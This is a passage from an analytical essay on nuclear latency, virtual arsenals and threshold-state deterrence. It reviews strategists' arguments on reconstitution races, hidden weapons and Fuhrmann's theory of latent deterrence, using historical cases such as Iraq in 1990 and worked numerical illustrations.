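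If both governments reason like this, the same facts can lead to peace or war. Both wait if each believes the other is calm, but if each believes the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first, and each can see that the other has that reason. Neither has to be greedy or aggressive for this to happen, since V is only 10 throughout. In this example, a rumour can end crisis stability, the condition in which neither side can gain by striking or arming first.

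The value of s depends mainly on how well the attacker knows where the rival's plants are and how well they can withstand attack. Schelling expected that finding the exact location and readiness of enemy plants would become every intelligence agency's highest priority, which would tend to raise s for everyone. Burying or dispersing the plants would lower it, though protecting every part of a rebuilding programme is difficult.

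Mazarr considered it "highly unlikely" that states racing to reassemble their nuclear weapons would adopt doctrines that called for launching them as they became ready. Ford finds little basis for this confidence. He thinks the winner of the race may have a powerful incentive to strike unless the loser's capacity to rebuild is invulnerable, and that stated doctrine would do little to restrain it. He also observes that advocates of de-alerting usually assume that governments under pressure will launch early whatever their official policy.

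Ford's argument is stronger, since a cautious peacetime doctrine does not change V, C or s. However, Mazarr was defending a scheme in which states keep finished warheads in storage. The loser of a race might then be only a few days behind, leaving the winner less time to plan and carry out an attack. Mazarr's confidence is harder to justify for Schell's scheme, in which the loser might be weeks behind.

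In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) questions how much a few nuclear weapons could achieve. Following the historian Ward Wilson, he argues that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when Union forces surrounded the Confederate armies. A handful of nuclear weapons would not be much use against an army. Bollfrass adds that the major powers would have accepted this before they disarmed, and would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

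This reply is weaker because Schelling's winner would first attack the rival's nuclear facilities, which may be few and easy to damage, rather than its cities or armies. The beliefs that persuade one group of leaders to sign a treaty may also not survive a change of government or the first months of a losing war. Schelling had argued in *Arms and Influence* that the hardest task for any international force would be to stop a major country from rearming. A threat to use nuclear weapons against that country would have very little credibility, and the alternatives he listed included invading it. Bollfrass is right, though, that governments would weigh the drawbacks of rebuilding first, so the "urge to preempt" need not be irresistible.

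There is some historical evidence about what governments do with a nuclear monopoly. The United States had one from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme that ended it. Schelling himself counts about eight later wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons and that side did not use them. He asks whether a government would lose a war without using nuclear weapons. The United States did so in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan even though it failed to win there.

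But the nuclear power in those wars was never racing an enemy that might have its own bomb within weeks. The United States, the only state to gain a nuclear monopoly during a world war, used its weapons. Schelling recalls that people still wonder whether, if Germany had not already surrendered, the United States should have dropped a bomb on Berlin and then demanded access for teams to destroy the German nuclear programme. The record therefore gives some reason to expect restraint in a peacetime crisis, but much less reason to expect it in a total war, the case that worried Schelling most.

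### The comparison with 1914

Schelling, Kahn and Waltz all compared a world of virtual arsenals with Europe just before the First World War. In 1914 the continental powers relied on reserve armies, which they had to call up and send to the frontier by rail. The side that got there first could attack while the other was still unready. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling stresses that a country got ready for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one, so its enemies could not tell whether it was acting out of caution or aggression.

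Russia faced this difficulty in July 1914. Full mobilisation would have been a sensible precaution against a German attack, but it would also have threatened Germany and might have led it to mobilise. Mobilising only against Austria would have been less provocative, but the Russians could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one, so it would have left them exposed if Germany attacked. Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, required it to reach its main objectives before the larger Russian army was ready, so Germany could not wait while Russia mobilised.

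A reconstitution race would have much in common with this. A factory that makes warheads for deterrence looks like one that makes them for attack. A country that starts late may be unable to catch up, so each country has a reason to start on weak evidence. Schelling also feared that leaders would not understand the systems they controlled. He quotes the historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of national leaders in 1914 about how the mobilisation systems they relied on worked. Leaders in a disarmed world would be managing a rebuilding plan that no government had carried out in a crisis.

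The comparison is weaker in other respects. The railway timetables of 1914 gave leaders only days to decide, whereas rebuilding a nuclear force from materials and factories might take weeks or months. Stopping a mobilisation halfway threw the system into confusion, but a government could probably halt work on a warhead and resume it later without much damage. It would still worry that its rival had not stopped. An army could also attack as soon as it reached the frontier, while a half-built warhead is unusable. Virtual arsenals that states could reassemble in a few days would be closer to the 1914 case than ones they had to manufacture.

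Schelling did not think that mobilisation always leads to war. He suggested that if the powers of 1914 had all been islands, an invader would have had to cross rough water in vulnerable troopships. The defender would have had the advantage, so nobody would have gained much by moving first. He also allowed that some instability can make governments more careful, as people may sit more still in a canoe than in a rowing boat. The stability of a disarmed world therefore depends on whether being first to rebuild would bring a large military advantage, which it would if the other side's plants were easy to destroy.

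Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems who supported de-alerting, was more hopeful about the race. He expected countries to raise the readiness of some forces gradually. Once a few weapons were on alert, they and the invulnerable weapons still in reserve would provide "ballast" to steady the rest of the crisis. He thought further preparations need not alarm the other side, which might not even see them. He reported that the Soviet Union apparently raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing.

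Ford calls this "a rather astonishing concession" and asks why, if a few weapons on alert make a crisis safer, it would be wise to take weapons off alert or abolish them in the first place. The challenge is fair, but the two positions are compatible. Taking weapons off alert may prevent accidents over many quiet years, even if having some on alert is safer during the few weeks of a crisis. A supporter of virtual arsenals could accept both claims and argue that the first matters more.

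The main problem with Blair's argument is that the stabilizing effect he describes comes too late. The most dangerous period is between one side's first weapon and its rival's, when only one side has a weapon on alert. His Soviet example is also a problem because, although preparations that nobody notices will not provoke anyone, inspectors are supposed to notice them. If they cannot, a violator can get much further ahead before the others start.

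Schelling recalls that Cold War strategists faced a similar dilemma. They wanted steps to increase readiness in a crisis to be invisible, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy could tell when nobody was taking them. On balance they concluded that a force should need as little mobilisation as possible, whereas a virtual arsenal depends almost entirely on it.

### Hidden weapons

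The race described so far assumes that every state starts with zero weapons, which Kahn doubted. In passages that Ford cites, Kahn wrote that disarmament would create such strong incentives to cheat that "we must presume" that some states would hide weapons or components, in case the other side did the same. Without a reliable way to deal with "the clandestine nuclear cache", he thought a disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable".

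Cheating matters less when arsenals are large. If two countries have 2,000 warheads each and one hides another 20, it has added only 1 per cent to its arsenal. If both are supposed to have none, hiding 20 gives the cheater a monopoly. Kahn concluded that a treaty on large arsenals could tolerate small violations, but that total disarmament depended almost entirely on there being no violations.

Ford makes the same point using an American test for verification, which is whether inspectors would catch a violation before it became militarily significant. When arsenals are large, inspectors may have years to catch one. In a world without nuclear weapons, he argues, a violation becomes significant as soon as anyone has a single weapon.

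A cache also lengthens the violator's monopoly, because its weapons are already built. If the violator announces them at once, rivals that need eight weeks to build a force are still eight weeks behind, even if their factories are just as good.

Experts disagree about how many states could hide the materials needed for a weapon. Schelling wrote that his freezer could hold enough plutonium for a bomb, and that a government could evade radiation detectors by storing it at the bottom of a well. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower put success in any doubt. Waltz thought that any nuclear country with sensible leaders would cheat on an abolition agreement. Bollfrass replies that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide the materials needed to stay close to a weapon. Even if he is right, those are the two countries whose cheating would matter most to the rest, and he relies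 on better relations between them to prevent it.

Some supporters of abolition point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons even though many countries have the technology to make them. Ford finds the example discouraging. The convention has no verification or enforcement system, some states have never joined it, and others have kept weapons programmes after joining. He doubts that the nuclear powers or the disarmament movement would accept nuclear abolition on those terms.

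Secret weapons have drawbacks for the state that hides them. They cannot deter or coerce anyone while they remain secret, and revealing them would unite many countries against their owner. Any new designs would be untested. The owner also could not be sure that no other state had hidden weapons, and if Kahn was right that cheating would be common, a state that revealed its cache might find that it had no monopoly. This might make a violator more cautious, but it is a poor foundation for a treaty, because the restraint would come from each state's suspicion that the others were breaking it.

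### Factories, quick attacks and allies

Waltz thought deterrence without weapons was a mistaken idea, even leaving aside the risk of cheating. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, Waltz (1997) answered Schell's line about factories deterring factories. As Ford quotes him, he wrote that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods" and that only their products could deter. At best, he wrote, factories offered "deterrence one step removed".

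Taken literally, Waltz's objection goes too far. A deployed missile also deters only because of what people expect it to do later, and leaders can fear weapons that a factory has not yet made. The objection is still useful because it identifies a delay that a virtual arsenal adds. A threatened state with a deployed missile needs only to decide to fire, but a state with only a factory must first decide to build a weapon and finish it before the enemy destroys the plant, and the enemy can try to exploit that delay.

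An aggressor could try to win before its victim finishes rebuilding its nuclear weapons. Waltz used an old Cold War scenario known as the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city before its opponents can mobilise. If the victim needs eight weeks to rebuild and the aggressor takes the city in one, the victim can threaten nuclear war seven weeks later to get it back. But by then the aggressor has had time to rebuild as well, and the victim may decide that one city is not worth a nuclear war.

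Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they also worried that an aggressor might plan its attack to finish before the victim could rebuild its nuclear weapons. Ford accepts that nuclear deterrence is already weak against small attacks, which is why strategists were discussing a small attack on Hamburg even when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. Abolition would make the problem worse, because an aggressor would not have to fear nuclear weapons during the attack.

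Strong conventional forces could fill some of the gap by making a quick victory unlikely. But they would have to be ready all the time, since the scenario leaves no time to prepare. Schelling asked whether a major power could keep conventional forces "ready for every contingency" without a nuclear backup. Maintaining such forces would be expensive for countries that now depend on nuclear weapons partly to save money on armies.

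Virtual arsenals may also fail to protect allies. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear power promises to defend other countries as well as itself. Waltz recalled that many people doubted this promise even when the United States had many thousands of warheads. He thought a threat to build weapons would be "shaky" protection for a country's own territory and worthless to its allies. The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz disagree. They suggest that states unable to build nuclear weapons could ally with former nuclear powers able to rebuild theirs, an arrangement they call "plausible and effective".

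A quick attack on an ally would severely test their proposal. The protector would have to begin rebuilding its nuclear weapons for another country's sake, knowing that this might start a race in which its own plants became targets. An ally that doubted the protector would do this might want to be able to build weapons itself.

### Many countries at once

The political scientist Brad Roberts called the most alarming version of this "wildfire" proliferation. Countries that see others preparing to rebuild quickly improve their own preparations, which worries still more countries. If one of them then begins to build, many others may follow. Ford thinks that if the major powers deliberately planned for reconstitution, they would encourage other states to turn the incidental capacity of their civil nuclear industries into organised programmes.

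Schell had expected the nuclear balance at zero weapons to be less complex than the Cold War balance. Ford thinks this unlikely, and arithmetic supports him. Two countries form one pair of potential rivals, while the ten to sixteen countries in Schelling's forecast would form 45 to 120. Each country would have to consider how fast every other could rebuild and whether several might act together. Most of these pairs would have no quarrel, but a country that rebuilt out of fear of one neighbour could frighten several others.

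Fear of setting off widespread rearmament might also discourage governments from responding to a violation. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, questioned whether any American president would restart weapons production, except against an extraordinary threat, if many other countries would immediately do the same in response. The weapons inspector David Kay thought politicians often avoid finding violations because they do not want to face the consequences. Between the wars, for example, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles.

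Schelling describes governments that start to build weapons on weak evidence. Wilson and Kay describe almost the opposite danger, that governments will hesitate even when the evidence is good. Hesitation would help a violator, because each week of delay would prolong its monopoly. Both dangers could exist in the same world, where governments might overlook a slow violation for years in peacetime and then overreact to a rumour during a war.

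Having many latent states could also make a first strike less attractive. To keep its monopoly, the winner of a race would have to destroy the capacity of every country likely to oppose it. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of success against each, and the chances are independent. Then s is 80 per cent against one rival but only 33 per cent against five, which is too low for a strike in the earlier illustration even when W is −60. Müller similarly argues that the combined missiles of the other countries could overwhelm a violator's defences. Ford points out that this works only if the violator expects the others to rebuild and act together. The calculation also assumes that having more rivals does not make waiting more frightening, but in a wildfire it probably would.

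### States that want more than nuclear deterrence

All these arguments assume that a state loses any advantage from rearming once its rivals have rearmed too. Ford observes that this is true only if nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons. Some governments want them for other reasons. They may fear a neighbour's larger army or its chemical and biological weapons, or want the status.

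A state with a weak army could benefit from the return of a nuclear balance. If neither it nor a much stronger neighbour has nuclear weapons, the neighbour can invade and win. If the weaker state rebuilds its nuclear weapons and the neighbour follows, an invasion could end in nuclear war, so the neighbour may decide against it. Schell's threat of matching rearmament will not deter a government that prefers this balance to its present position. Such a government may even hope that the threat is credible, because it only wants to be safe and has no wish to use a monopoly.

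Waltz thought other countries would feel this way mainly because of the United States. He argued that no country can build a conventional defence against it, and that only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from imposing its will. Abolition would therefore suit the Americans, who have the strongest conventional forces, much better than the countries that fear them. He also believed abolition would make the world "safe for the fighting of World War III", because he credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace among the great powers. If he was right, the wars in which Schelling expected reconstitution races to begin would become more common.

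That last claim is hard to test. Bollfrass points out that Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought without mentioning nuclear deterrence. Waltz also said that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, but Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999. Neither conflict became a major war, so his broader point may still hold.

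Foreign Policy In Focus accepts that NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Red Army in Europe and that some states want them for prestige. But it objects to Ford's suggestion that disarmament advocates think nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons. It argues that most advocates took up the cause because they feared a state would use the weapons offensively.

Being able to rearm when a rival does would not remove the disadvantage of a state with weaker conventional forces. A treaty could try to reduce the difference in conventional strength, but the strongest powers would then have to limit their armies as well as their nuclear weapons. Other countries could promise to defend the weaker state, but it would have to believe that promise before it disarmed.

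## How one threshold state can deter armed rivals

A threshold state, one close enough to a nuclear weapon that other countries plan for the possibility, often has rivals that have nuclear weapons. It cannot hope for a nuclear monopoly, so the race that Schelling described does not arise. To deter its rivals, it only has to make an attack look worse than leaving it alone. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) argues that a state can sometimes do this without a finished weapon. He accepts much of what Waltz and other critics say about the dangers of latency, but thinks they were wrong to dismiss it as a deterrent altogether.

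### Three kinds of threat

In what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if another country attacks it. It doesn't need to threaten to use them, because a rival's bomb is unwelcome even if it stays in storage. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* contrasts North Korea, whose ruler the United States could now depose only at enormous risk, with Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, which had no nuclear weapons. A newly armed state may also take more risks or have an accident, and voters may blame the leader who provoked it into arming. President Nasser of Egypt made a threat of this kind in 1961, when he said Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them, implying that it would not if Israel held back.

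Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, since the state threatens to build a bomb and then use it. This threat can work despite the delay because governments seldom turn to nuclear weapons in the first days of a war. Fuhrmann dates the first real American attempt to invoke them in Vietnam to October 1969, about four years after the first combat troops arrived. A threshold state in a war that long would have time to build a bomb. Fuhrmann quotes an unnamed Japanese defence official who thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit the country, even one with no nuclear warhead. North Korea would then have to consider that Japan might later use them.

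In deterrence by doubt, a state has no bomb, but its rivals are not sure of that and may hold back in case it can retaliate with nuclear weapons immediately. Fuhrmann does not count Israel after 1967 as an example because almost everyone believes it has nuclear weapons, even though it has never confirmed this. Counting it would make latency look more effective than it is.

A threat to build a bomb is the easiest to believe, but carrying it out would hurt the rival least. A threat to use one is far more frightening but harder to believe, because the user would suffer too.

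### Iraq's attempt at a quick bomb

Fuhrmann uses the Gulf War to illustrate doubt. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and an American-led coalition formed to drive it out. Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium, but its plants were still far from producing weapons material. It did have a stock of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected.

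In mid-August the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to divert this fuel, extract the uranium, enrich some of it further and build a weapon within six months. Albright (1997) took part in the inspections that later uncovered this plan and draws on them in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. According to IAEA findings reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq planned to build a set of fifty centrifuges for the enrichment. If everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough material for one low-yield device by the end of 1991.

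The work was already several months behind when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before that summer, and that a missile warhead would have taken much longer. The design nearest completion was about 120 centimetres across, but Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed one 70 to 80 centimetres across.

The coalition's commanders could not be sure of any of this. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops as they crossed the desert. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, American intelligence thought Iraq could build a device in six months to a year, but that it would be too big for a missile. In December 1990 a British newspaper report, reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, estimated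 that Iraq could build one in as little as a year.

The doubt was therefore real, but it did not prevent the war. The coalition bombed Iraq for five weeks, began its ground offensive on 24 February and declared Kuwait liberated four days later. The intelligence estimate may even have been a reason to attack early, because a country that might have a bomb in six months is safer to fight now than in a year.

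The crash programme could not have deterred anyone, because Iraq kept it secret. The public learned of it only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995) reported. The generals worried instead about what they already knew or suspected of Iraq's nuclear work. Fuhrmann claims only that Iraq brought its nuclear capabilities into world politics without possessing a bomb. That is true, but Iraq also began building a weapon after the confrontation started and lost the war before it could finish.

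Saddam could have waited to invade Kuwait until Iraq had nuclear weapons. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iraq's older enrichment effort would probably have given it a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded.

### When doubt can replace weapons

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use game theory to examine when doubt about a state's weapons can deter an attack. In their model, a large armed power faces a small unarmed one, which can pay to develop advanced weapons but may fail. The large power can learn whether the small one has tried or succeeded only through inspections, which the model assumes are always accurate.

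The small power does not know whether the large power's leader is a hawk, who will attack in any case, a dove, who will not attack at all, or an opportunist, who will attack only if he or she thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The large power, in turn, worries that the small power's leader may be a "crazy" type who would share nuclear weapons with terrorists.

If inspections always reveal whether the small power is armed, an opportunistic large power will attack whenever inspectors find no weapons, so the small power tries to build them. Without inspections, the opportunist might hold back for fear that the small power has weapons, which gives the small power less reason to build them. Refusing inspections can therefore reduce proliferation, and in some cases every type of large power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed.

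Ambiguity helps everyone on the large power's side only when the weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. If they cost so much that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the large power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm with or without inspections, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has.

Doubt also deters only if some small powers in this position actually arm. If none did, an opportunist would know that and attack. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that outsiders may not know how much the weapons would cost a given country. Countries that can build them cheaply do so and the rest don't. The large power cannot tell which countries are armed, so the armed ones help deter attacks on the unarmed ones.

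An armed country will not always want to reveal its weapons, because the large power may take the announcement as a sign that the country's leader is the dangerous type and attack to disarm him. But as long as the weapons stay secret, some opportunists will guess wrongly and attack a country that can hit back. Because of these mistakes, ambiguity can help the large power while hurting the small one.

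Saddam Hussein apparently reasoned much like the small power in the model. By the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The doubt did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003 and gave Iraq's suspected weapons as its main public reason.

In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) compare a world where governments can arm secretly with one where inspectors can check. They find that deterrence through ambiguity is the best available outcome for the two sides only under limited conditions, and that ambiguity otherwise leads to arming and conflict.

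### Why these threats can fail

The delay before punishment can weaken deterrence. A rival has to foresee that a country with no bomb today might have one later in the war. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on leaders to be so far-sighted. A rival that does foresee it may still expect to escape punishment, by stopping the programme with sanctions, aid or bombing, or by winning the war before a bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939.

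People also care less about consequences that come later. Fuhrmann compares the attacker to a bank robber who is certain to go to prison, but only in five years. The leader who starts a war may have left office before the other country gets its bomb.

Carrying out the threat to build nuclear weapons would also hurt the threshold state, which would have to pay for them and risk sanctions and the loss of allies. The state can repeat the threat but carry it out only once, since a country that has built the bomb is unlikely to give it up. South Africa is the only country that has fully dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself. A rival may therefore doubt that the state would build the bomb over a minor dispute.

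Finally, the programme may provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants. A country with some other quarrel might also try to settle it by force before its opponent becomes stronger, and a neighbour might start its own weapons programme. Fuhrmann thinks a state that encourages doubt runs the greatest risk, because its rivals may believe they have little time left to act.

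### Illustration: a bomb in six months or in two years

The expected harm to an attacker from delayed nuclear retaliation is the chance that its victim finishes a bomb in time, times the chance that the victim then uses it, times the damage it would do, discounted for the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker would gain 30 from the war and discounts future losses by 20 per cent a year. The chance of use is one in ten, and the damage is 1,000.

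| Time needed for a bomb | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of use | Discounted damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 50% | 10% | 894 | 45 |
| Two years | 5% | 10% | 640 | 3 |

The six-month threat deters because the expected loss of 45 is more than the attacker would gain, but the two-year threat does not deter. Most of the difference comes from the chance that the threshold state finishes its bomb before the rival wins, and much less comes from the rival's impatience. If that chance were still 50 per cent with a two-year delay, the expected loss would be 32, just enough to deter.

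That chance depends on the war as well as on the nuclear programme. Iraq planned to build its bomb in six months, but it had only about five between the order and the start of the bombing. Even a country that needed only two months would be too slow against an enemy that gave no warning and won in six weeks. But if the attacker wants only a piece of territory, the victim's government will probably survive and can build its bomb afterwards. It might be reluctant to use the bomb over the lost territory, but the attacker would still have a nuclear-armed enemy as a neighbour.

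### What makes the threats stronger

Fuhrmann's first condition for success is a working enrichment or reprocessing programme that rivals know about. Countries have taken about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and ten to produce significant quantities. A state with a working programme has already done the slowest part of the work, so an attacker has less time to stop it from building a bomb. The state will usually also have several sites, which are harder to destroy than one.

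Building a plant also makes rivals think about the bomb. Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb about equally fast in the early 1980s. Argentina was working on fissile material and its neighbours worried about it, but Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974 and Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone worried about a Belgian bomb. In the early 2000s, before its first nuclear test, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, some plutonium in a glass jar. According to Fuhrmann, officials then told the American visitors, who had seen no weapon, that they had seen North Korea's deterrent.

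Buying a reprocessing plant is more convincing evidence that a state wants a nuclear option than a speech is, because the plant is expensive and may anger powerful allies. When South Korea tried to buy one from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn the government that its whole security relationship with the United States was at risk. Few governments would accept that risk unless they seriously wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

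The threat must also concern something important to the threshold state. Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, but nobody could have expected Japan to build the bomb in response. In the illustration above, if the chance of nuclear use over a small incident is one in a thousand rather than one in ten, the expected cost of the six-month threat falls from 45 to less than 1.

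Serious threats are more likely to change a government's mind. They make it fear another attack, stir up nationalism and may lead it to leave the treaties that restrain it. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, staff at the American National Security Council thought a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability. Argentina lost and announced the next year that it had enriched uranium, but it never built a bomb, so the staff had overestimated the danger. Such a mistake helps a threshold state because deterrence depends on what its rivals believe, but Britain fought anyway.

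Fuhrmann's remaining remedy is visible restraint. A state can join the NPT, admit inspectors and avoid work useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. This signals to rivals that it could build a bomb but does not intend to unless attacked. They then have less reason to bomb its plants or start their own programmes, and the threat to build becomes much more effective.

### Illustration: when a threat to build deters

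The earlier condition for deterrence, (p − q) × C > B, also applies to a threat to build a bomb. The punishment is now the state getting the bomb, so p is the chance that it will get one if attacked, and q is the chance that it will get one if left alone. C is how much worse off the attacker would be if the state got one. B is everything else the attacker would gain by attacking, minus its losses from fighting. In this hypothetical example, C is 100 and B is 30.

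| What the rival believes | p | q | (p − q) × C | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state will probably stay unarmed if left alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Yes |
| The state may well build the bomb anyway | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| An attack would set the programme back | 0.3 | 0.4 | −10 | No, even if B is zero |

As before, a higher q is enough to make the threat fail. In the last case, a strike would lower the chance of a bomb by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to the attacker. The attacker would accept losing several aircraft for that, even if it wanted nothing else from the war.

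The value of p also depends on the kind of attack. An invasion of a border province might persuade a government to build the bomb while leaving its nuclear plants intact. A raid on the plants might persuade it just as firmly but leave it less able to build one. The same programme could therefore deter an invasion while giving a rival reason to bomb the plants.

An attacker can misjudge how a strike will affect a state's pursuit of the bomb. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would otherwise build atomic bombs. According to Albright, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, later told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the raid. Jafar had reasons to blame Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before 1981. But if he was even partly right,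 the raid destroyed one route to the bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. The later strikes on Iran's plants may also have strengthened Iran's determination.

### The decision tree

Fuhrmann arranges his conditions as a decision tree, with a question at each branch.

| Known enrichment or reprocessing? | High stakes? | Visible restraint? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Failure, and the programme may still provoke others |
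| Yes | No | Any | Failure, because carrying out the threat would cost too much |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Threats to build, or to build and use, may work. Doubt is unlikely to. Instability is unlikely |
| Yes | Yes | No | Doubt, or a threat to build and use, may work. A threat to build is unlikely to. Instability is possible |

Japan has the plants, so whether it can deter an attack next depends on the stakes. Its ability to build a bomb would not deter a brief intrusion into its airspace, but it might deter a missile attack if Japan also shows nuclear restraint. Japan meets that condition because it is a member of the NPT and accepts IAEA inspections. Fuhrmann would therefore expect its threat to build nuclear weapons to have some effect, and perhaps also its implied threat to use them once built. Japan does not benefit from doubt about whether it already has a bomb, because no credible analyst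 thinks it does.

Restraint and doubt conflict because restraint requires rivals to believe that the state will stay unarmed if left alone, while doubt requires them to fear that it may already have a bomb. Inspectors who confirm that it has no bomb make its restraint easier to believe, but they also show an enemy that it can attack without facing immediate nuclear retaliation. If the state turns the inspectors away, the enemy has to worry about that retaliation, but it may also conclude that the state will get a bomb whether or not it is attacked.

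Deciding whether to reveal its military strength is especially awkward for a state with more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyses a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Proving that it is weak would reassure the second adversary but tempt the first to attack. Whether ambiguity is the country's best choice depends on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

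A state that mainly wants to stop a rival from going nuclear can only threaten to build a bomb too, because nobody would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country merely for building one. The state can make that threat only while it holds off building a bomb itself. Even then, the threat may fail if the rival is more afraid of someone else. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, it probably expected the test to make South Korea more interested in the bomb, but it was more worried about the United States.

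### Can rivals believe in restraint?

The closer a state gets to a bomb, the harder it is to prove that it will stop. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that once a state can produce fissile material and make it into a weapon, others come to see a bomb as inevitable. In the second illustration, progress therefore raises q as well as p. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the threat weakens because the difference between them falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

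Fuhrmann replies that treaties, inspections and a visible absence of weapons work can still reassure rivals, though he admits that treaty membership is an imperfect guide to intentions. Yugoslavia, for example, promoted the NPT while secretly breaching it. Iraq was also a member, and the uranium it diverted in August 1990 was under inspection. Dishonest governments can easily sign a treaty, so signing is weak evidence that a government is honest.

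More demanding forms of restraint are more convincing. A government that keeps only a small stock of enriched uranium and allows frequent inspections gives up some of its ability to build a bomb quickly, which it would be reluctant to do if it planned to build one. But this restraint also weakens its threat by lengthening the time it would need to build a bomb. The state needs to be close enough to finish one during a war, yet far enough away that rivals would notice in peacetime if it started. If rivals need three months to detect and respond to a dash for the bomb, they would have to trust a state that could finish in one month. They would have time to respond to a state that needed six months, and that state might still deter an enemy that expected a long war.

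Even good inspections reveal only what a government is doing now, and a new leader might decide to build weapons. The threshold state has to persuade its rivals that it would build them if attacked but not for any other reason. This is probably easiest for a country like Japan, which has had the necessary plants for decades without using them for weapons, and hardest for one that has only recently built them.

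### Can the theory be wrong?

Because Fuhrmann expects latency to work only sometimes, his theory could fit any outcome. An analyst can say that latency may have deterred an attack when none occurs and, when one does, decide afterwards that the stakes were too low, the delay was too long or the state showed too little restraint. Both favourable branches of the tree end in "possible success", which is compatible with failure. Fuhrmann also predicts that states will obtain the benefits inconsistently and that these may be small.

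Iraq in 1990 shows how easily this could happen. If its unfinished enrichment work doesn't count as a known capability, the tree leads to failure at the first question. If it does count, Iraq falls on the branch for high stakes without restraint, where success was possible but did not occur. The coalition's attack fits the theory either way, so it is weak evidence.

Comparing many countries tests the theory better. Fuhrmann predicts that states with larger fissile material plants should have more influence than those with only laboratories, and that latency should help in serious disputes but not in trivial ones. States that show restraint should also do better than those racing to build a bomb. It would count against the theory if racing states did just as well, or if latency protected countries from minor incidents as much as from major ones.

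Such a test works only if the researcher classifies each programme without looking at what happened to the country. Fuhrmann defines restraint for this purpose and classifies programmes by their political aims, including whether the state was trying to build weapons as fast as possible. Rivals, however, respond to how a programme looks to them. A state that was secretly racing but seemed restrained might get the benefits of restraint, yet a historian with access to its archives would classify it as racing. Such errors would tend to make restrained and racing states look more alike than they are, so they cannot easily explain why Fuhrmann finds that restrained states did better.

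## Keeping a dormant weapons capacity usable, protected and verified

Fuhrmann's first condition for latent deterrence is a working enrichment or reprocessing programme that rivals know about. A lone threshold state may find this fairly easy to maintain, because the same plants and staff can serve a civil industry. Disarmed great powers would have a harder task, because they would have to keep the means of making and delivering warheads in working order for decades without any warheads to work on, protect them from attack, and let inspectors check that nobody had begun to build weapons. Most of the evidence on whether this is feasible comes from the United States, which has tried since the 1990s to rely less on deployed weapons and more on stored warheads and factories.

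### Surviving an attack

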